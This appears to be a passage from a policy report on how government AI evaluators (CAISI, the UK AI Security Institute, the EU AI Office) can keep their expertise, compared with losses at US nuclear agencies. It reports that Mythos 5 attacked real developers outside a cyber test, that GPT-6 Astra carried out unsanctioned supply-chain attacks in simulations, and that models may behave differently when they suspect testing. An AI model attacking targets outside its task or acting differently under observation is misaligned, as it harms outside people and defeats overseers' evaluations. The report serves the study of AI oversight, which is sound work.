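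Outside auditors could investigate this, but the proposed 2027 budget would cut funding for the NRC's inspector general by 24 per cent. The agency has also been slow to act on outside advice. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (June 2026) reported that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations GAO had considered most urgent a year earlier. The recommendations concerned the security of radioactive materials, the use of risk in decisions and the licensing of advanced reactors.

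### Where oversight did shrink

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that had trouble remaking Fogbank, lost a smaller share of its staff than the NRC, but auditors found a clearer effect. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, found that the agency's federal workforce had fallen by 236, or 11.9 per cent, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025. The people who left included nuclear engineers and contract specialists. As at the NRC, most of them retired or resigned, and the agency hired very few people during 2025.

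NNSA's civil servants supervise about 70,000 contractor employees, who do most of the work on nuclear weapons. The number of contractor employees for each civil servant rose from about 35 before the cuts to about 40 afterwards. Meanwhile, the workload was the largest since the Cold War. After criticism from GAO, NNSA had begun to plan its workforce properly in 2024, but it stopped the next year in response to presidential directives.

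Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that GAO found the agency had cut back some of its oversight of nuclear material security because it had fewer staff. The government is therefore doing less to check whether anyone has stolen material or the contractors' guards have become careless, though this does not mean that either has happened.

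## Government evaluators of frontier AI since 2023

The government bodies that test frontier AI are only about three years old, whereas the nuclear agencies took decades to build the expertise they are now losing. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, when ministers and AI executives met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the technology's dangers. The European Commission set up its AI Office a few months later. None of the three has been through cuts like those at NASA or the NRC. The American body has had the most trouble, mostly from losing its leaders.

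### Three names in three years

The US body began as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. It could not force a company to provide a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before release, and by the end of that year it and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company.

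The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The same month, news organisations reported that NIST expected to dismiss about 500 employees who were still on probation. The institute had done most of its hiring in the previous year, so it stood to lose much of its staff. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people, but the threat showed that new agencies are vulnerable to cuts, because civil service rules mostly protect long-serving employees and new agencies have very few of them.

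In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) describes this as a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, alongside a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. The centre continued to test models, and that September it published an evaluation of several from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

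CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. A Commerce Department official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, which makes the resignation less alarming. But the department expected to name a successor within weeks, and in November the centre still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, was also running the centre.

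By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has also lost other staff and receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading AI companies are American. If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits and overheads (a guess, but probably a reasonable one), $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. An office of 40 people can do useful work, but the departure of a director and a few senior colleagues is a large loss at that size.

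The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Public evidence doesn't show whether it had too few people to finish them, found weaknesses it didn't want attackers to read about, or was told to keep quiet. The halt makes the centre's institutional memory easier to lose. A published evaluation stays available after its authors leave, and outsiders can see how they reached their conclusions, while an unpublished one may survive only as a file that a successor has to know about and be able to interpret.

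### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

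In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but their account fits the plan that Reuters described. The arrangement was already unstable, because Cairncross, one of the two people to whom the centre's officials were to report, lost his job within six weeks of the plan becoming public. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*, reported his removal on 20 November and said that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace him.

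Some people think the move could help the centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because CAISSI has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, and a small office inside NIST is far from the people who decide what to do with a worrying result. An evaluator that the president's advisers listen to is harder to leave out of those decisions. The Challenger accident showed how much an examiner's standing matters, since nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

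Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. History gives the critics some support, since Congress created the NRC to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the administration's AI "czar", to coordinate efforts to maintain American leadership in the technology. An evaluator close to that effort may find it awkward to report that a leading American model is dangerous.

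By November, neither side could cite much evidence. The centre's budget was still $10 million. The centre had stopped publishing before the plan to move its officials became public, so the move cannot have caused the halt. But Kratsios and Cairncross had been invited to co-manage the centre months before. If the three officials go to the White House and spend their days advising on policy, they will immediately have less time to run tests or teach the people who run them.

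### Staff and pay in Britain and the European Union

The British government turned an existing AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name signalled a narrower focus, but the institute kept growing. In 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff. Most salaries it advertised that year were between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical skills allowance that most British civil servants don't get.

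The European Commission has said that its AI Office has more than 125 staff. That figure is not comparable with the British one, because the office also employs lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, and only part of it deals with the safety of the most capable models. It has hired many of its technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, with basic pay starting at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances. They pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, so they keep more of their salary, but fixed-term contracts make some turnover inevitable.

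The EU's AI Act lets the EU office demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. The British and American bodies lack these powers and depend on companies agreeing to cooperate.

None of the three bodies can match what the companies pay. The general US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, while in 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Quite a few government evaluators have accepted the lower pay for the sake of the work, but the gap gives every good one a constant reason to leave. There are no comparable turnover figures for the three bodies, so it is hard to tell how many leave.

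### What evaluators learn by practice

To evaluate a model, staff give it a task under controlled conditions, record what it does and judge the result. Staff can do much of this by following a manual, but the parts that determine whether a result is meaningful depend heavily on experience.

Elicitation means setting up a test so that a model shows the most it can do. A model's score depends on its instructions, the software tools it can use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. If an evaluator chooses any of these badly, a capable model fails and looks the same as a weak one. Evaluators therefore need the kind of patience the Moscow physicist had with his sapphire crystal, because several low scores in a row may mean either that the score is right or that nobody has adjusted the set-up properly.

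Designing the tests also takes practice. The British institute began its cyber testing by adapting public capture-the-flag contests, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these puzzles were unrealistic and fairly simple, and they did little to represent the monitoring that a real company uses to catch intruders. The institute therefore started to build its own cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. Its designers had to learn which operating systems, network layouts and defensive tools made a range realistic enough to be informative.

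Evaluators also read transcripts, the records of everything a model wrote and did during a test. When a score shows that a model reached the goal, the transcript may show that it did so by guessing, by exploiting a mistake in the test, or by doing something nobody had imagined. In one of the British institute's cyber tests in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real software developers outside the test and sent one of them malicious code, which the developer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm in the real world. The institute then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

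Nobody could read all of those. At 30 seconds a message, four million messages would take

4,000,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 33,000 hours,

or more than 18 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Software has to do most of the searching. But someone must first decide what to search for, and then recognise whether an odd passage matters. The Davis-Besse inspectors had a similar problem, on a smaller scale, with the plant owner's monthly reports.

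Perhaps the hardest judgement is whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When a model does not state its suspicion, the evaluator has the harder task of inferring it from small signs, and may judge the model to be safer or more dangerous than it is. The model might behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or attack a target it would otherwise have left alone because it thinks the target is part of an exercise.

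This complicates some of the institute's own work. After the incident with Mythos 5 and similar ones involving other companies' models, the institute wanted to know whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would also attack targets outside a test. Trying this on real systems would have been reckless, so the institute used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the entire scenario. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The comparison between models is useful, but how often GPT-6 Astra would do the same on a real network is harder to say, because that depends partly on whether it treated the simulation as real.

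### The Zero Energy test

The institute used nearly all of these skills for its cyber range report of December 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the institute then built a series of harder ranges, of which Zero Energy was the hardest, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency.

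Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path that its designers had put there for a model to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's summary of its technical report, explains that the range was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a way into a company network on its own. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do rather than what OpenAI would let the public do with them.

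| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures from the institute. They show how much can depend on one choice in elicitation, the time limit. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, which might have seemed generous, at least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs would have counted as failures. With a 15-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have failed as well. The report would have been much more reassuring, even though the network and the models were the same.

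Leaving out the planted path made the results more realistic but harder to interpret. When designers put a weakness into a range, they know the path and can measure how far along it a model got. Without a planted weakness, a failure may mean that the model is too weak or that the network has no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became informative only once another model had succeeded. Evaluators must also work out from the transcripts what a successful model did. The institute noticed that the models had formed hypotheses, run experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges. Only someone who had read transcripts from the earlier ranges could have made that comparison.

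The institute had set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this as a head start and notes that no security team was watching the network. Both conditions would make the attack easier than one on a real company.

The institute disclosed the error along with the result, and still judged that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models' cyber capability as "Critical". This seems reasonable, though it depends on how much the extra access mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are some evidence that it didn't matter much, provided that this older model had the same access, since it should also have benefited if the error had made the network easy to enter. The extra access could still have made a very hard task just easy enough for only the newer models to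 complete. Repeating the test on a corrected network would be the best way to find out.

The error got through even though the institute had built the range with SpecterOps, a specialist security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. A design review does not necessarily catch mistakes made later, during building. A less experienced team could easily have missed the error and published 12 successes out of 12, or found it and discarded a result that was still important.

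### Where the older cases fit badly

The damage at NASA and the NRC lasted so long because the lost skills took years to acquire and stayed useful for decades. It isn't clear that either is true of AI evaluation. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the models beat it in the first test. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". An expert in capture-the-flag puzzles who left the institute in 2024 took away knowledge that was about to lose most of its value. A talented newcomer who has spent a year working with current models may be more useful than a veteran who hasn't.

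Some skills stay useful for longer. Someone who has learned to distrust a convenient result, or to ask whether a failure comes from the model or the set-up, can do the same with newer models. De Zoete's surprise also shows that up-to-date knowledge didn't help the institute predict how long its own test would last. Still, evaluators probably take less time to qualify than staff at the NRC.

Some invented numbers show how that changes the effect of a cut. Take a unit with 30 qualified evaluators. Thirty per cent leave each year, the unit hires nine people a year, and each takes one year to qualify. Using the first section's formula, the number of qualified staff is

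S(t) = 0.7 S(t−1) + h(t−1).

The number of qualified evaluators normally stays at 30. If ten leave at once in year 0 and the unit can hire nobody in year 1, the number falls immediately to 20, recovers to 23 in year 1 as the last recruits qualify, and drops to 16 in year 2. It is back above 25 by year 5. The agency in the first section reached its low point in year 8 and took until year 16 to get back above 80 per cent of its former strength.

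High turnover therefore makes a unit recover faster from a single loss, because many of the people who left would soon have gone anyway. It also makes a hiring freeze more dangerous. In a one-year freeze, the NRC would lose perhaps a tenth of its staff, while the hypothetical evaluation unit would lose nearly a third. After two or three years, the evaluation unit could barely function.

Government AI evaluators also have less institutional memory to lose. The NRC's knowledge of boric acid went back to 1979, whereas CAISI has only a few years of past decisions. But agencies make many of their most consequential choices when they are new. For an AI evaluator, these include what counts as a dangerous capability and how strong the evidence has to be. The people who made those choices may be the only ones who know which were carefully reasoned and which were guesses made to meet a deadline. If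 they leave early, their successors could treat the guesses as rules.

Layoffs matter less than they did in most of the earlier cases. NIST's threat to its probationary staff did less harm than people feared, and since then the centre is known to have lost mostly leaders, one who was fired and one who resigned. Competition for staff is the more persistent danger. NASA had the same trouble in the 1980s, when private firms paid engineering graduates up to a quarter more. Private firms pay experienced AI researchers at least half as much again, and shares can make the gap far larger. More recently, the reviving nuclear industry has been hiring the NRC's experts. The part of those agencies' record that applies to AI here is therefore about ordinary attrition, which stopping layoffs would not fix.

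AI has started to do some of the evaluating, which has no close equivalent in the cases from the 1960s to the 1990s. Petri uses language models to simulate whole test scenarios, which saves people from building them. Separately, staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in the set-up of a test copy of their own research platform. They found several, including a previously unnoticed one that let malicious users impersonate other people. The models were good at finding these faults, which are the same general kind of mistake as the one that affected Zero Energy.

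If this goes on, a unit of 40 people could do work that once needed several hundred, and losing five of them would matter less. But evaluators would have to know when to trust the software, just as the bomb designers did with their simulations and the shuttle's engineers did with their model of debris damage. Using AI as the evaluator adds a further problem, because the best models for the job usually come from the companies under examination. A model might miss flaws it shares with the model it is checking, or judge that model too leniently. People who have read many transcripts themselves are the most likely to notice, and there will be fewer of them if software does all the reading.

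Mistakes in AI evaluation may also come to light sooner. A flaw in a reactor design can go untested for decades. When a developer releases a model that evaluators have wrongly judged to be poor at hacking, many people start using it within days and some will try to hack something, so evaluators can learn of the mistake quickly. This is less likely for dangers that should appear rarely, such as help with a biological weapon, or for a model that behaves well until the stakes are high. In those cases, as with the NRC's faster reviews, a clean record is weak evidence that the assessment was right.

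Finally, several bodies can test the same AI model, whereas no other agency could inspect American reactors while the NRC was short of staff. The British institute examined three OpenAI models for its Zero Energy report and expects to test other companies' models too, and some developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company. If CAISSI closed, others could still evaluate frontier AI, but the US government would lose much of its own ability to do so. Unless it relied on Britain's evaluations, it would have to take the word of the developers or of evaluators who depend on them for access.

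### Where they fit better

Even with nearly 1,800 civil servants, the shuttle programme had some technical areas that were "one-deep", meaning they relied on a single expert. A centre with a few dozen people will have many such areas, because testing frontier AI requires experts in subjects as different as biology, hacking and model training.

Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that a unit needs eight separate skills and has two people with each. Every person has a one in four chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that both people with a particular skill leave is 1/16, so the chance that the unit completely loses at least one of its eight skills is

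1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 40 per cent.

If the unit had six people with each skill and the same rate of departures, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent. A large agency can usually cover for people who leave, while a small one with the same attrition rate can expect to lose a whole skill every two or three years. The calculation also understates the small unit's risk because it assumes that departures are independent. Colleagues with the same speciality often know the same employers, and when one leaves for a company, the other may well be approached too.

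The other strong parallel is that supervisors depend on the companies they supervise for most of what they know. FirstEnergy had videotapes of the rust on its reactor, but the NRC did not ask for them. An AI company knows how it trained a model, what its own tests found and which problems it fixed. For Zero Energy, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, with the safeguards off. It could do this only because OpenAI allowed it. The tests alone could not have shown whether a different version of the model, or a better set of tools that OpenAI uses internally, would have done better.

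An evaluator in that position needs to know what to ask for, as the visitors to Collins's laser laboratories did. Someone who has trained large models may think to ask whether the company tested an earlier version that behaved differently. An evaluator without that experience will tend to work through a standard list, and the company can answer every question on it truthfully without mentioning the earlier version. The NRC can require a plant's owner to answer, and prosecutors could pursue FirstEnergy for misleading the agency, but the US executive order on frontier AI that Trump signed in 2026 only asks developers to submit models for voluntary review. In September he asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not explained how it would check whether they were doing it. A supervisor with so little formal power has to rely more on having the technical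 skill to ask questions that a company finds hard to brush off.

Hiring from the companies would give a government institute this knowledge but take away some of its independence. Former developers bring friendships, habits and sometimes a belief that a particular company is the responsible one. Because the field is small, evaluators may also hope to work next for the company whose model they are testing.

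AI companies' interest in the size of their evaluator is less simple than that of nuclear plant owners, who paid for their regulator and had a reason to want it smaller. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want a competent examiner because a favourable report from one would be more credible than the company's own assurances. It may also prefer dealing with a single federal centre to meeting separate demands from different parts of the government. Either way, its request suggests that developers do not see the centre, at its current size, as much of an obstacle.

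## Ways of keeping expertise in an AI evaluation agency

A government AI unit is most likely to lose expertise because skilled people leave for better-paid jobs. Other agencies developed most of their remedies for older workforces that were shrinking or close to retirement, so some suit AI evaluation much better than others.

### Planning cuts by skill

In 1997 GAO listed 13 practices for agencies that offer buyouts. It compared them with a 1996 buyout law and the instructions the White House budget office and OPM had issued under that law.

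| GAO's practice | In the law or instructions |
|---|---|
| Decide how buyouts will serve the agency's goals | Yes |
| Work out how fewer people will do the work | Yes |
| Check that this won't cost more than the cuts save | No |
| Aim buyouts at particular jobs and keep critical staff | Yes |
| Forecast who will accept | Yes |
| Compare the savings with those from layoffs | No |
| Put people who cannot yet take ordinary retirement first | No |
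| Exclude people when paying them to go makes no sense, as in hard-to-fill jobs | Yes |
| Have people leave early in the financial year | Yes |
| Make anyone who returns repay the money first | Yes |
| Pay extra into the retirement fund | Yes |
| Keep the offer short | Yes |
| Track who leaves | Yes |

GAO was mostly trying to save money, and some of this advice could harm expertise. Buyouts save more when they go to people who can't yet retire, because many people who can retire would have left anyway. But those who can't yet retire might have stayed for another twenty years. A buyout offer that is open only briefly also leaves less time for handovers. GAO did say that agencies should weigh the practices against their other needs.

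The six agencies that GAO examined had granted 5,948 buyouts by late spring 1997. The tax service ranked applicants in ten tiers, and the agency that runs federal buildings generally excluded its inspector general's staff. GAO had limited evidence for its view that these programmes worked better than earlier ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs made about three-quarters of the payments, and GAO did not verify what the agencies told it or measure whether they had kept their skills.

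In 2015, the NRC offered 105 targeted buyouts to supervisors, project managers and support staff because it had too many of them. According to its *Strategic Workforce Plan* (2016), 49 people left. The agency had more difficulty finding out which skills it lacked. It counted about 150 surplus staff and 120 vacancies, but decided the figures were unreliable because each office had its own rules. Some offices marked a post as unfunded because its holder was about to retire, and others because its holder was the newest recruit. So an office could report both a surplus reactor inspector and a vacancy for the same job.

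The same plan noted that 60 per cent of the staff could retire within five years, but described a wave of departures as highly unlikely because attrition was normally 5 to 6 per cent. The forecast was fairly accurate for several years, until attrition roughly doubled in 2025 and 2026.

A unit of 50 AI evaluators might need a few days a year to maintain a list of who can do each job unaided and who is learning it. The list would mainly help with hiring, because managers could recruit a second specialist before the first one resigned. It would not prevent resignations or stop a government from dismissing everyone on probation.

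### Passing on knowledge before people leave

Miriam Cohen, then the NRC's personnel chief, described the agency's ten-year-old knowledge programme in *Creating a More Agile Agency Through Knowledge Management* (2016), a blog post for ATD, an association of workplace trainers. Offices used text, audio and video to record what departing experts knew. To pass on tacit knowledge, they used mentoring and had newcomers shadow experienced colleagues. The NRC also interviewed the people involved in major events soon afterwards, as it did after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

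Cohen thought the worst outcome would be an expert with 35 years' experience leaving and the agency scrambling to record their knowledge in three weeks. The NRC seems to have come close to this in 2025, when it gave supervisors toolkits for quickly interviewing departing staff. The losses were far larger than the NRC had planned for and might have done more damage without the programme, so this doesn't prove that the programme failed. But Cohen gave no evidence on results, and she was describing her own office's work. After twenty years, there is still no good measure of how much knowledge the programme preserved.

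The evidence on training is slightly better. In a pilot, the NRC qualified resident inspectors based on how well they did the job instead of which courses they had finished. The NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2025) reported that they reached basic qualification one to two months sooner and were as capable at that stage as conventionally trained inspectors were at full qualification. The slides don't give the number of trainees or the method used to compare the two groups.

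AI evaluators have an advantage in training recruits because they can keep a complete record of what they examined. A recruit could read an old transcript, decide whether the model had cheated, and then discuss the case with the evaluator who first handled it. Repeating this would show the recruit which oddities an experienced evaluator stops to look at, including some the evaluator would never think to mention. But if everyone in a unit of 50 spent half a day a week teaching or learning, the unit would lose the equivalent of five people's work. Some of the lessons would also go out of date as models change, so it makes sense to start with the reasons behind decisions that last, such as where the unit set its danger thresholds.

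### Better pay and faster hiring

The US government already has many ways to pay specialists more and hire them faster. Agencies can ask OPM to approve critical posts at salaries of about $250,000. Up to 800 are allowed across the government, but agencies have filled only a small fraction of that number. OPM can also let agencies skip the usual ranking of candidates by granting direct-hire authority, as it did for several kinds of AI job in December 2023. GAO found in 2016 that agencies had used 105 hiring authorities in one year, but that 20 of them accounted for about 91 per cent of appointments.

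Special pay and hiring powers can take years to set up. In December 2014, Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create its own pay and hiring system for cybersecurity staff. The department had to design new grades, tests and salary rules, and it didn't open the system until November 2021. If an AI unit waited as long, the models it had planned to hire for would be several generations out of date.

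Managers also have ordinary reasons not to use these powers. Each exception needs paperwork and senior approval, and colleagues who do similar work may resent it. The NRC had barely used the powers Congress gave it in 2024 because it first wanted better data on its staff's skills. Most importantly, the powers usually come without extra money. If CAISSI had 40 staff and paid each $100,000 more, the raises would take $4 million of its $10 million budget.

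Even then the agency could not match the companies' pay, but quite a few people might stay if the gap were smaller. The British institute's technical allowance is the closest working example, though it is hard to say how much it helps without turnover figures.

### Fixed terms and loans from industry

An agency can also plan for people to leave. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, employs about 100 programme managers on terms of roughly three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave each year. The agency has done well with this system for decades. However, its managers decide which research to fund, and permanent officials and long-serving contractors provide much of the continuity. An evaluation unit with only short-term staff would have nobody to provide that continuity.

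President Biden's executive order of October 2023 started a drive to hire AI specialists, and a year later the White House counted more than 250 recruits. Many came through fellowships or on fixed terms, which were quick to arrange and attracted people who didn't want a government career. But these recruits had little job protection, and TIME reported in 2025 that many had lost their jobs or left under the new administration.

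In December 2025 the Trump administration announced its own scheme, the US Tech Force, to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year posts paying roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Partner companies, including Google and OpenAI, could also lend experienced managers, who would take leave from their jobs.

A two-year term is short for evaluation work. If an evaluator takes a year to qualify, a two-year term leaves one year of reliable work, compared with three in a four-year term. Conflicts of interest are a bigger obstacle. US law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. An engineer on leave from Google who still holds Google shares could not normally test Google's models, and it would be awkward to have them test a competitor's. Even an engineer who has sold their shares may have a conflict of interest if they hope to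 return to Google.

Staff on loan from industry therefore seem better suited to building test ranges and software than to judging models. Universities are a safer source of evaluators, because a borrowed professor usually has a permanent job to return to. A 1970 law already lets universities and some non-profit organisations lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years at a time.

### Technical bodies outside the civil service

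The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company in California, has given the Air Force independent advice on rockets and satellites since 1960. It is one of several research centres that the federal government funds but does not run. These centres set their own salaries and can see contractors' confidential data. In return, they may not compete with those contractors for work.

The Aerospace Corporation's engineers check a rocket's design and data independently of the manufacturer. A company that does this for decades can build up the tacit expertise that agencies lose when they hand technical work to contractors. But centres like the corporation also depend on the government's budget. In the 1990s Congress limited how much work the Pentagon could buy from them, and the corporation shed engineers.

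Three Titan IV rockets in a row then failed in 1998 and 1999. In the last failure, someone had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 into the upper stage's software, and the error left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit. Nobody's checks covered the number used in flight. An Air Force review blamed weak engineering discipline and unclear responsibility, among other things. The Air Force then restored more independent checking, and a long run of successful launches followed. Newer rockets came into use at about the same time, so the checking doesn't explain all of the improvement.

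Outside bodies can also lay people off faster than the civil service does. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA, laid off about 530 people in February 2024, 325 that November and 550 in October 2025. MITRE, which runs several federal research centres, announced 442 layoffs in 2025 after the administration cancelled some of its contracts.

This arrangement already exists in part for AI. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a task force that included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have nuclear and biological experts that a small office could not employ full-time. A permanent AI centre at one of these laboratories could pay more than the civil service and outlast a change of director at CAISI. It would cost more per person, and the government would still need a few strong evaluators to decide what to ask the centre and to judge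 its answers.

### Examiners inside the company

The NRC began placing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s. Its rules require a plant's owner to give them free office space and access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The inspectors see the plant every day, which is probably the quickest way to learn how it normally runs. To keep them from growing too close to the owner, the NRC has usually moved them to another site within seven years.

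Bank regulators also station examiners at the largest banks. The law requires senior examiners to wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they supervised. But examiners who find a problem don't always get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six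 évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and gave each a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.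 Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

| Examiners | Time on site | Limits on what the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | Usually up to seven years | The NRC withholds security details and trade secrets |
| Bank examiners | Often several years | The regulator keeps most findings confidential |
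| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on models it uses only internally |

With the first two groups, a government agency decides what to keep secret, and it can issue orders whether or not it publishes anything. The AI evaluators cannot issue orders, so publication is their main way to pressure a company, and the company has some control over it. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly agree to such delays, which make sense when the finding would help an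 attacker.

METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the board that oversees OpenAI. These protections are useful, but readers who learn that a company removed important evidence still can't judge that evidence.

The first results from Anthropic show the value and the limits of the arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that for a related assessment METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, held about fifteen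 interviews and took no payment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

At 40 hours a week, that comes to 1,100 hours. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting Davis-Besse in 1999, when the plant was short of inspectors. The work is very different, and METR was answering one question rather than watching a whole site, but the comparison gives a sense of how small METR's effort was.

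Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it lacks the independence, staff and authority of a bank supervisor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic in November counts against the claim that it lacks independence. The claims about staff and authority still hold, because Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and could end it.

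Access to employees may be the weakest part of OpenAI's version. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

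Embedding is still probably the best way for outsiders to learn how frontier models are built, because they work beside the people who build them. But the expertise stays with METR and Apollo rather than the government. METR can also afford to compete for staff. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times CAISI's annual budget, although the money may have to last several years. The government could send its own evaluators to work alongside these teams if the companies agreed or the law required it.

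### Steady funding and the 2026 bills

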